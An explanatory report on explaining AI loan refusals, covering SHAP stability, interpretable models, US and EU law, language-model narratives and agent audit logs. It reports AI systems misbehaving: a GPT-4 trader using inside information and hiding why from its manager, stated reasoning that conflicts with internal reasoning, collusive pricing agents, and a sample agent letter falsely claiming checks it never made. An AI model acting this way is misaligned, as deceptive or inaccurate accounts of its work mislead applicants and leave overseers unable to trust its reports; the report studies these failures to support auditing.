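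Repeatability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is sound. A bank can make SHAP more repeatable by condensing the background applicants into a few representative clusters. But in a test on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three factors calculated this way differed from those calculated with the full background by more than the reference level in 78 to 90% of comparisons.

### Stability across borrowers and models

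Studies that average over many borrowers give more reassuring results. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models' overall SHAP rankings agreed at 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. The customer's credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Factors in the middle of the rankings were much less stable, and one took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

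*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype that combines a credit model with agents, using 1.35 million loans from the US platform Lending Club. The overall SHAP ranking of factors barely changed between 2017 and 2018, with a correlation of 0.996. This result supports the use of SHAP by validators more than its use in refusal letters, because an average over thousands of borrowers can stay stable while the reasons for individual borrowers change.

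How stable an explanation is seems to depend on the type of model. In fraud detection, *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) measured how well SHAP rankings agreed across 30 samples of the test data. Agreement was 0.99 for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and about 0.50 for two neural networks. However, each model had its own version of SHAP, which may explain part of the difference. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) cites a finding that credit explanations also become less stable as defaults become rarer in the data, which is a concern because most borrowers repay.

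Even routine data preparation can change the SHAP values used to explain a decision. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model on US census data to predict who earned over $50,000, then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands. Of the 120 people in the test, at most 5.8% had a change in predicted class. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of the 120 kept the same predicted class but had a large change in the SHAP value for age. The ranking of the factors barely changed. If the same holds for credit, a letter that only names the factors would be safer than one that also gives points for each.

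Patel also found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when the same calculation was repeated. But LIME ranked as the most stable method in the German Credit comparison, perhaps because researchers measure stability in different ways.

### The cost of an interpretable model

Many of these disagreements disappear with a purely additive model such as a points table. Once the bank has chosen a baseline, Shapley values, LIME without a penalty and removing one fact at a time all give the same points. Banks mainly object that such models predict less accurately.

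Researchers usually measure how well a credit model predicts default with the AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which models that combine many smaller ones gained 0.03 to 0.05 in AUC. Pratama and Tseng found a larger gap, 0.954 for their complex model against 0.866 for logistic regression. At the cut-offs they chose, the logistic regression would have wrongly refused 570 of 5,095 good borrowers and the complex model only 40. The wrongly refused borrowers would have benefited more from a more accurate decision than from a clearer letter explaining the refusal.

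But logistic regression is among the simplest interpretable models, and better ones come much closer to the accuracy of complex models such as XGBoost. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets, some of which were unrelated to credit. On the 24 real-world datasets, the explainable boosting machine averaged about 0.908, level with XGBoost and about 0.001 behind the leader. In *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026), a logistic regression that made fuller use of borrowers' credit histories performed about as well as XGBoost and significantly better than an ordinary logistic regression. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) constrained a tree model to respond to some inputs in only one direction, so that, for example, more arrears could never help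 an applicant. The constraint did not reduce accuracy, though the credit data were synthetic.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) is more favourable to complex models. Its interpretable model scored 0.900 and its complex model 0.917, and the paper argues that adding explanations to a complex model afterwards reveals almost as much as the interpretable model would have. This is a fair argument for keeping the complex model where it is really more accurate, but it does not remove the instability that Hwang and colleagues measured. Together, the results suggest that a bank cannot assume an interpretable model would be much less accurate, so it has to test a good one on its own data.

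*How Simple Can It Get?* points out that interpretable models such as rule lists, trees and additive models become harder to follow as they grow. Most also need tabular data as input, so they cannot replace the part of an agent that reads documents.

*ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers at the insurer AXA, proposes a decision tree for text. At each branch, a language model answers a plain-language yes-or-no question. On text benchmarks, the tree matched or beat methods that simply prompt a language model. In lending, one question might be whether the bank later reversed a debit. A reviewer could see the question and the answer, though the language model could still answer wrongly.

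### Whether the law prescribes a method

US law comes closest to prescribing a calculation. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, describes two acceptable ways to identify the specific reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The lender may also use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either method.

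The commentary accepts two baselines, which may produce different reasons for the same refusal. It does not specify how similar the results of a third method must be. It also assumes that each factor has its own points, as in a scorecard. In the fictional model, however, a missed payment has no fixed number of points, because its effect depends on the applicant's debts.

In 2020, the CFPB noted that these example methods dated from 1982 and that their application to AI models might be uncertain, according to regreport.info's *CFPB ponders fit between AI and adverse action notices under ECOA* (2020). It also described the accuracy of explanation methods as uncertain. In May 2025, the agency withdrew guidance that included its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) on complex algorithms.

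Regulation B's commentary is stricter about the result, requiring that the reasons be accurate and include every principal one. If two runs of SHAP on the same applicant rank different factors highest, the lender will struggle to show that either list meets this standard. Where a lender combines a scoring system with a judgemental assessment, the CFPB adds that the reasons must come from the component the applicant failed. If a court applied the same logic to the fictional agent, the bank would take its reasons from the scoring model and would not have to mention how the agent read the statement.

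EU law also leaves the method open, since the CJEU named a counterfactual as only one possible form of explanation. The Financial Stability Board's advice to combine explanation methods is sensible but needs care. Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP and LIME scores and concluded that, when the two methods rank factors differently, the average produces a third ranking that does not represent a consensus. A bank would learn more by recording where the methods disagree than by averaging their scores.

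The CFA Institute reports that there is no universal benchmark for explanations, so a bank also cannot point to an accepted test of their quality. It can still choose and record a baseline in advance, calculate Shapley values exactly when a model has few inputs, and otherwise report the spread across several runs, as Hwang and colleagues recommend. It can also rerun the model once for each reason it intends to give, with that reason removed. The fictional refusal would need three such runs, and one would show that a longer account history alone would not have secured the loan.

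## Decision narratives in plain language

A decision narrative explains in ordinary language why a firm made a particular decision. To explain a refusal, a bank can attach a fixed sentence to each possible reason, have a language model rewrite a factor attribution as prose, or ask the agent why it acted. The resulting letters may look alike, but they draw on different evidence and can be wrong in different ways.

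None of the laws that apply to the fictional refusal requires a narrative. The GDPR requires clear and plain language, the Consumer Credit Directive a clear and comprehensible explanation, and Article 86 of the AI Act a "clear and meaningful" one. US lenders can comply by giving a short list of specific reasons. *Tell Me a Story!* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) proposes narratives as a way to comply and cites Article 12 and recital 58 of the GDPR as legal grounds, but those passages call for concise, plain wording, which a list can also provide.

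In the three sample letters below, a note in brackets follows each statement that is false or that nothing in the bank's records supports.

### Fixed sentences

Lenders have long used reason codes, which are short labels for factors such as "missed payment". Staff write a sentence for each code in advance. When the bank refuses a loan, software ranks the factors and prints the sentences for those at the top. The fictional applicant would receive something like this:

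> We cannot approve your application. Our principal reasons are that you missed a payment *(false)*, your debts are high in relation to your income, and your account history is short.

If the codes match the right factors, this method cannot produce a made-up reason or present a favourable factor as unfavourable. Its errors come from earlier steps, such as the misread bank statement or an unstable ranking. A code can also be too general to convey the real reason. The applicant's account history is short, but calling this a principal reason is questionable because a longer history alone would not have secured the loan. The bank can check the wording of each code once, then compare the printed codes with the scoring record for each refusal.

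*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a variant for agents, in which the bank converts its policies into formal rules and a proof checker blocks any action it cannot prove compliant. A language model then turns the rule that failed, such as a debt-to-income limit of 0.43, into a plain-language notice. Rashie describes this notice as a one-to-one translation of the rule, but the proof does not cover the notice's wording, which the language model could still get wrong. The checker would also accept a record of a missed payment that never happened.

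### A language model that rewrites attributions

Martens and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of how SHAP works, and a table with the value and SHAP value of each factor. They then asked for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences about the factors with the largest SHAP values. A similar prompt might produce this letter:

> Your application scored 560, and we require 620. The main reason was a missed payment in March *(false)*, which suggests that you have had trouble keeping up with your bills *(unsupported)*. Without it, you would have scored 625 *(false)*. Your debts are also high relative to your income. Finally, your account is fairly new, and newer customers are more likely to fall behind *(unsupported)*. Keeping the account open longer would be enough for you to qualify *(false)*.

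The correct figure is 640. The figure of 625 comes from treating the missed payment's Shapley value as the effect of removing that payment. Nothing in the attribution supports the remark about newer customers, though it may well be true. *How good is my story?* (2024) distinguishes a narrative's faithfulness to the SHAP table from assumptions like this one, which cannot be checked against the table.

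### The agent's own account

A bank can also ask the agent to explain itself after the refusal, or quote reasoning that the agent generated along the way. Suppose that the log shows one reading of the bank statements, one call to the scoring model and then the refusal. The agent might still write:

> I examined your bank statements and double-checked the payment you missed in March *(false)*. I weighed it against your income, debts and account history *(false)* and concluded that you would struggle to repay a new loan *(unsupported)*. Your score of 560 confirmed my assessment *(unsupported)*.

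The agent did not check the payment twice, and the scoring model did the weighing. The log contains no assessment that the score could have confirmed. Even so, this letter is the most likely to convince an applicant that the bank took care. To check the letter, the bank needs the log. To check claims about what drove the decision, it also needs to run the agent again with altered inputs.

### The case for sending a narrative

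A narrative may be persuasive, accurate about the facts, faithful to the cause of the decision, or any combination of these. The fixed sentence about the missed payment is faithful, because that entry did lower the score, but it is inaccurate. If a bank refused someone because of a postcode rule but cited their high debts in its letter, the letter could be accurate without being faithful. The agent's account above is persuasive but neither accurate nor faithful.

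The argument that a narrative satisfies the duty to explain needs more than persuasiveness. It can be set out like this:

1. The law requires an explanation that the customer can understand.
2. People understand narratives better than the output of explanation methods.
3. The narrative reports that output, or the agent's reasoning, correctly.
4. The output or reasoning identifies what caused the decision.
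5. A customer who knows the cause can contest the decision or qualify next time.

The law does require an intelligible explanation, so the argument depends on the other four premises.

### Whether people understand narratives better

Martens and colleagues asked members of the public, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, whether narratives offered a convincing interpretation of a model's decision, and over 90% said they did. But these participants had not seen the SHAP values, so they could not tell whether the narratives matched them. The prompt for the narratives also limited their length and asked for a closing summary, which Martens and colleagues note can make a narrative more persuasive. In a survey of data scientists, who did see the SHAP values, 83% said they were likely to use such narratives to explain decisions to a general audience.

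In another survey, participants took the role of a bank employee and answered eight questions about credit decisions, four with a SHAP chart and four with a narrative. They got significantly more of the comprehension questions right with the narratives. This supports the premise as stated, but a SHAP chart is a weak baseline. The survey did not test a short list of reasons, which is the realistic alternative for an applicant.

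Explingo (Zytek and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model, the narrator, to write an explanation and another, the grader, to mark it for accuracy, completeness and fluency. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users preferred Explingo's narratives to SHAP plots. Again, this is evidence only about what people like to read. A bank that adopted such a grader should send the letter only if the explanation passes on accuracy, so that a high mark for fluency cannot make up for a false reason.

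Zhang and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC built a system to find money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move the proceeds of fraud. A detection model scores each customer on 280 factors. A language model running on the bank's own hardware receives the ten largest SHAP values and lists red flags for an analyst, who decides what to do. In live use, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts they reviewed, up from 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. The new detection model could account for all of that improvement. The evidence that the narratives help comes from analysts' feedback that they could judge more easily whether an alert was plausible.

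### Whether narratives match the attributions

OCBC also tested three language models on 20 alerts. Evaluators rated the narratives without knowing which model had written each one. The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, which averaged 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.65 for Qwen3-Next and 2.55 for Gemma 3. The most common errors across the three models were misread ratios of credits to debits and exaggerated SHAP values, some ten times too large. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test could not show how the models would describe an innocent customer.

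One of the published sample narratives contains a possible error that the scores do not reflect. It refers to an "entity" that has existed for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The 32 years may be the customer's age, since days since birth was the detection model's most important factor. The analyst confirmed that the customer was a money mule, but the reason given in the narrative could still be wrong.

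In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured errors on a larger scale. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, including German Credit, and had five language models explain each decision from its three largest SHAP values. Another language model extracted the facts stated in the narratives for comparison with the input. The researchers checked 100 narratives by hand and found the extraction fully correct for 94. The table shows the results for German Credit.

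| Language model | Applicant's facts correct | Direction of effect correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Direction matters most to an applicant, because a reversed factor becomes a false reason for the refusal. Even the best result, 98%, means about six reversed factors in every 100 letters with three factors each. Across all four datasets, 86% of the reversals presented a favourable factor as a reason for the adverse decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". In the German data, for example, having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical" both counted in the applicant's favour. Both sound like bad signs, and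 GPT-4o mini never described either correctly.

Such errors can affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini ranked the checking account first regardless of its SHAP value. The checking account was less often the main factor for women, so the model identified the main factor correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women. Withholding the applicant's sex would not remove this kind of error, since it comes from the other facts in the file. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor GPT-4.1 showed such a difference in faithfulness between groups.

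Pratama and Tseng examined one credit narrative in detail. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Their scoring model put the probability of default at 94%, mainly because of the loan's size. The narrative, written by a small language model with 2.7 billion parameters, omitted the loan's size and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and venture plans, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's general assumptions about credit overrode the evidence. That could explain the statement about the venture, but hardly the one about income, since most people would assume that a high income helps. One case also cannot show how often this happens.

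### Automatic checks on the wording

Pratama and Tseng recommend three checks before anyone sees a narrative. Every factor it names must be among those supplied, each must have the right direction, and the most important one must appear. If the narrative fails any check, the bank sends fixed text instead. These checks would have stopped their faulty narrative. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts each factor's rank, direction and value and compares them with the SHAP table, and another uses any mismatches to write corrective feedback.

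*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) adds an arithmetic check. The baseline, the stated contributions and any remainder must add up to the stated result, and every number in the text must come from that calculation. The fictional applicant's attribution passes because 700 − 65 − 60 − 15 = 560. The check would catch the invented score of 625 because it isn't in the calculation.

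Comparing the narrative with the SHAP table would not catch the missed payment, because the agent had already entered it in the data and a narrative that repeats it would match the table.

Tiwari took a different precaution in the CredWise prototype, which shows the reviewer the model's prediction and SHAP values, extracts from lending policy, database results and the combined summary as separate items. This makes the reviewer less likely to mistake generated text for a model output or a bank rule. Tiwari tested the combined output on one applicant and confirmed that the required items were present, but did not test whether the summary described them correctly.

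### Whether an agent's stated reasoning is faithful

An explanation that an agent writes after a decision cannot have influenced it, but reasoning that a model generates beforehand might have. Researchers have tested this mainly by altering the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

The early results were discouraging. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted misleading cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the cues swayed the models' answers but never appeared in their explanations. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or removed steps from it, and found signs of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such models acknowledged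 relying on a hint less than 20% of the time.

The faithfulness of a model's reasoning also depends on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer. A model may need its written steps for a long calculation but not for judging whether a short text is positive or negative.

More recent models show the same unevenness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test of 16 leading models from March 2026. The researchers removed one reasoning step at a time and counted it as necessary if the answer changed. In general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained to reason, 74 to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% on medical questions. A bank therefore cannot assume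 that a model whose reasoning is faithful on one task will reason faithfully about loan applications.

This test has limits. An unnecessary step may still be true, as when someone has two good reasons for a conclusion, either of which would have been enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have released new models since March that might do better, but a bank would have to test them on its own decisions to find out.

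#### Lending

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared language models' explanations of their own financial predictions with SHAP values for the same predictions. Ren and colleagues summarise the result as a mismatch between the inputs that the explanations named as important and those that drove the models' answers. The four models were small, and their AUCs for predicting loan repayment were only 0.59 to 0.67. SHAP is an imperfect standard, as its disagreements with other methods show, so some of the mismatch may come from SHAP rather than from the models' explanations.

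*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) found that when language models explained separate credit models without being given the factor rankings, the rankings they produced generally agreed poorly with SHAP and with logistic regression. A bank that wants a language model to write its letters should at least supply the attributions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats a model's explanation of its own credit decisions as an "unverified rationale" until someone has compared it with other evidence, which seems the right default.

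A bank can test whether a model's explanation of a particular decision is faithful without using SHAP. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which the model receives a prompt, generates reasoning and gives an answer. The tester then writes a new prompt that changes only the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning. If the reasoning was faithful, the new answer should change in the way the reasoning implies.

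Suppose the fictional agent had written that it would have refused the loan even with lower debts. The bank could rerun the application with lower debts, get a score of 640 and see that the claim was false. Because an agent can decide differently on the same application, the bank would need to run each version several times.

#### Trading

Ren and colleagues review several experiments in which trading agents' explanations proved unreliable. In one, researchers had GPT-4 act as a trader under pressure and gave it inside information. It traded on the information more often than not, and when it did, it usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a test in Alpha Arena, a contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, also found that a model's visible reasoning conflicted with its internal reasoning.

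*Faithful yet Collusive*, a 2026 study of pricing agents that Ren and colleagues also cover, shows that faithful reasoning does not guarantee good conduct. The model with the most faithful reasoning still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model stated its intention to cooperate, though its reasoning was otherwise unfaithful. A supervisor relying on the stated reasoning could misjudge both models.

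### True reasons that do not help

Even an accurate and faithful letter can leave the applicant no better off. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the US. The family has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone rules it out. A language model correctly explains that the assets exceed the limit. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the housing authority will still refuse it because of the home.

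Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without the applicant asking for something different. Let C be the cited facts that the applicant may change, and let R stand for any smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal by itself. The explanation is valid if

C ∩ R ≠ ∅ for every such R.

The letter must therefore mention at least one fact from each independent ground for refusal.

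In the fictional case, high debts and a missed payment together guarantee a refusal whatever the account history, and no combination lacking either one does. The only R is {D, M}, so a letter passes if it mentions the debts or the missed payment and fails if it mentions only the short history. Suppose the bank also refused anyone whose account was less than a year old, as the applicant's was. The history would then be a second ground, {H}. A letter that mentioned only the debts would be true, but paying them off would not get the applicant the loan.

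Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules from US benefits and computer access control, collecting 141,750 explanations. The five leading models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, gave valid explanations for 92 to 99% of requests that failed on several grounds, while the smallest models did so for 23 to 70%. The leading models' average fell to 84% for requests that failed on four or more grounds. Every weaker model did better when instructed to list every rule behind the refusal.

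These figures are generous, because an explanation counts as valid if some change to the cited facts would make the request succeed, even one the explanation does not suggest. When Arunkumar V asked three of the smaller models what the person should change and applied their advice exactly, the request succeeded only 17 to 21% of the time. Credit scoring may also be more forgiving than benefit rules, since a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

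The same study casts doubt on language models as graders. When three models rated whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, they gave 84 to 89% of explanations one of the top two marks, and these marks barely distinguished valid explanations from invalid ones. GPT-6 Luna separated the two groups almost perfectly (AUC 0.97) when it instead judged whether acting on the explanation would work. A bank that uses an automatic grader should therefore have it assess the outcome as well as the reasons.

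Sending a narrative is not enough to meet a bank's duty, because each premise after the first can be false. A narrative can meet the duty if the bank has verified the facts, calculated the reasons from the actual decision and checked that the text reports them correctly. For an ordinary loan refusal with three or four reasons, fixed sentences and a counterfactual meet the duty with the least risk. Language models are more useful in work like OCBC's, where the evidence is complicated and the reader is an analyst who can look at the account.

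### Citing a record for every statement

Ren and colleagues argue that an agent's explanation should be treated as a claim to test, not as a record. They would still allow a readable account of an agent's decision if every statement in it cites the records that support it. They propose this for auditing trading agents, and no law on loan refusals requires it, but it would work in lending too.

The rule would remove several false or unsupported statements from the sample letters. Nothing in the log shows that the agent double-checked the payment, and no document shows that the applicant had trouble keeping up with bills, so the bank would have to delete both claims.

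The letter might still mention the missed payment, because it could cite the agent's own entry. But Ren and colleagues rank an agent's own reasoning as the weakest kind of evidence, and they treat any record that the agent can rewrite as no better. The letter would therefore have to cite the bank statement and show the reader both the direct debit and the bank's reversal of it.

Even with the rule, someone still has to check whether each record supports the sentence that cites it. An employee who checked every citation would use up much of the time saved by automating the letter. A language model could check them faster, but the lenient marks in Arunkumar V's study suggest that it would approve too much. A letter can also cite a sound record for every sentence and still omit the most important fact, as Pratama and Tseng's narrative omitted the size of the loan.

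Explanations that use the word "because" are even harder to support. Records can show that the scoring model received a missed payment and returned a score of 560, but not that the missed payment affected the score. To show that, the bank can rerun the model without the missed payment. It has no equally simple test for why the agent misread the statement, since the agent may read the same pages correctly when run again.

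## Records and diagrams of an agent's reasoning path

To check an explanation of an agent's decision, a bank needs a record of what the agent did. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but says little about what they must contain, and the European standard that should supply the detail is still a draft. Researchers have described more detailed records that a firm could use to draw an agent's reasoning path as a timeline or a graph.

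### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 is a rule about design. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives three purposes that the logs must serve:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, including to fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification;
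- helping the provider monitor the system after release;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

For the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives a start date of 2 December 2027.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. If a vendor runs the lending agent on its own servers, the bank may control no logs, so it needs a contract that gives it a copy of the vendor's logs.

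The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a credit dispute. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an Austrian court found the company's explanation inadequate in 2019, and the CJEU did not rule until 2025. Banks may have to keep their logs longer because, as Ren and colleagues note, financial institutions must hold them as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

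The Act does not define "event", and an agent may take dozens of steps before it refuses a loan. A provider could log only the application, the score of 560 and the refusal, and argue that these were the relevant events. That argument seems weak for the fictional agent, because nobody could identify the risk of misread bank statements from a log that omits the step where the agent reads them. But the Act requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so providers have to judge in how much detail to record intermediate steps.

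Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the times of each session, the reference database and the people who verified the result, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance page from the company BAUER GROUP, wrongly applies the same list to every high-risk system. A lender that followed it would look for a reference database that its agent does not have, and would get no guidance on recording tool calls or extracted facts.

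*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions does not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI share the work. It says many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which such logs miss. The argument is persuasive as advice, since an entry that reads "approved by employee" does not show whether the employee opened the bank statement. It is less convincing as a reading of the law, because Article 12 mentions human reviewers only in its list of requirements for biometric systems, which suggests that lawmakers did not demand the same detail about reviewers elsewhere.

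Trading agents fall outside Article 12, since trading is not a listed high-risk use, but financial firms have other duties to keep records. US broker-dealers, for example, must either store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate any record that is altered or deleted. Ren and colleagues conclude that neither this rule nor the AI Act settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved documents, memory changes and reasoning.

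### Standards still in draft

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing a three-part standard, 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, listed all three parts as under development in July.

The logging part went to national standards bodies for comment in spring 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice. It is meant for every sector and has a section on remote biometric identification but none on agents. For technical detail it refers to ISO/IEC 24970, which had reached its final draft by June. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 provides the technical foundations and the European text connects them to the AI Act.

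According to VDE's summary of the drafts as they stood in December 2025, systems would log events during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. Much of the information to be logged concerns faults, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and component identifiers. A log built around faults could miss the fictional error because nothing failed technically. The agent opened the file, the language model returned an answer and the scoring model accepted it.

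DIN, the German standards body, published its edition of the human oversight part, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August. It took comments until 7 October and charges at least €105.20 for a copy. In a notice of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how the standards bodies develop these standards.

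Comments on a draft may also come too late to change the first edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary, faster procedure for the AI standards. A draft that gets a positive result at the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. Someone who objected that the logging draft neglects agents might therefore have to wait for a second edition.

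A standard gives firms a presumption of compliance only after the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews each standard to decide whether to publish that reference.

### The contents of a usable record

Ren and colleagues propose testing whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. They identify ten kinds of information, or signals, that a firm should record about a trading agent. The table applies these signals to the fictional loan, starting with those that the studies they surveyed recorded most often.

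| Signal | What it would show about the fictional loan |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | The agent's claim that it double-checked the payment |
| Time-stamped inputs | Which bank statements the agent opened, when, and where they came from |
| Model version and configuration | Which language model, prompt and settings produced the missed payment |
| Messages between agents | Whether a separate document-reading agent passed on the false entry |
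| Evaluation over time | How often the agent's past entries for missed payments proved correct |
| State and memory | Whether the agent stored the missed payment and used it again |
| Order linked to intent | The refusal, tied to the score and the pass mark behind it |
| Human intervention | That nobody approved the refusal |
| External records | The payee's own record of the March payment |
| Identical-input replay | Whether the agent misreads the same statements when run again |

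Each entry also needs an identifier that ties it to the decision. *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute's engineering guide to Article 12, matches the Act's requirements to an inference log, which stores each use of a model and its circumstances. An agent may use several models several times for one application, so the bank must link those entries by application number before anyone can follow the decision.

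Each fact an agent uses needs its own record of where it came from. In *Beyond LLM Wrappers*, Kumar GS and Tanniru (2026) propose recording the source system, record number and retrieval time for each fact, and the version of any software that transformed it. They work for Finteract AI, a company that builds financial AI systems, and draw on 15 of its deployments. Single-agent systems in those deployments made up invoices, discounts and other details at a rate of about 7–9%. The rate fell below 1% with several agents and checks against structured source data. The company did not run a controlled comparison, so the checks may not explain the whole drop, but an invented invoice is easy to catch when every invoice must have a record number.

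#### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an agent much as an auditor would, from weakest to strongest:

1. the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence;
2. internal records, such as logs of tool calls, orders and memory;
3. re-performance, in which someone runs the decision again, and stress tests;
4. inspection of the model's internal workings;
5. confirmation from outside, such as a broker's or an exchange's records.

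The top three levels are the ones that satisfy their rule that every stage needs some evidence outside the agent's control.

The ranking measures only independence, so a higher-ranked source may still miss an error that a lower-ranked one would reveal. Suppose the fictional agent misreads every reversed debit. Running it again would produce the same missed payment and appear to confirm the decision, but an internal log that preserved the bank statement's text would expose the mistake.

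### From a log to a timeline and a graph

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, provides much of the structure needed to diagram an agent's reasoning path. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation, including its start and end times and the operation that triggered it. A diagram can show the spans in time order as a timeline, or as a tree that links each operation to the one that triggered it.

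The project's conventions for generative AI define spans for agents and tool calls, although the project still classed them as in development in 2026. Ren and colleagues point out that the conventions contain nothing specific to finance, such as the time at which market data was current or the intent behind an order.

For the fictional loan, a timeline might look like this:

| Time | Recorded event | Input | Output |
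|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:01 | The application arrives | Application form | Instruction to assess it |
| 10:02:04 | The agent opens the bank statements | Statements for January to June | Text that includes "3 March, direct debit, 120.00" and "5 March, direct debit reversed, 120.00" |
| 10:02:19 | The language model extracts the facts | Text of the statements | High debt ratio, short account history, one missed payment (3 March) |
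| 10:02:21 | The agent calls the scoring model | The three facts | Score of 560 |
| 10:02:22 | The agent compares the score with the pass mark | 560 and 620 | Refusal |
| 10:02:30 | The agent sends the letter | Refusal and reasons | Letter to the applicant, with no human approval |

The error happened at 10:02:19, when the input contained the reversal but the output was a missed payment. A reviewer can see this only because the log preserved the text. Many logs would store just a file name and "success" for every step, including this one.

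Ren and colleagues connect the records with typed links, because a timeline shows the order of events but not where each fact came from. A "derived_from" link joins a belief to its source, "uses_context" joins a decision to information the agent had available, "delegates_to" joins a task to the agent that received it, and "validated_by" joins a record to whatever confirmed it.

Records and links form a graph that a reviewer can follow in both directions. In the loan case, the reviewer would start at the refusal and go back through the score and the missed payment to the debit of 3 March and its reversal two days later. The reviewer could then go forward from the missed payment to everything that relied on it. If the agent had stored the false entry and used it to refuse the same applicant a credit card, the reviewer would find that refusal too.

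Ren and colleagues trace their fictional NVIDIA trades in the same way. A loss on the ninth day prompts a review, which traces the purchases back to the altered headline. Tracing forward from the headline identifies both orders that relied on it and excludes an unrelated bond trade. A comparison with the broker's statement also shows that the agent was working from a figure of 3,000 shares when it held only 2,800.

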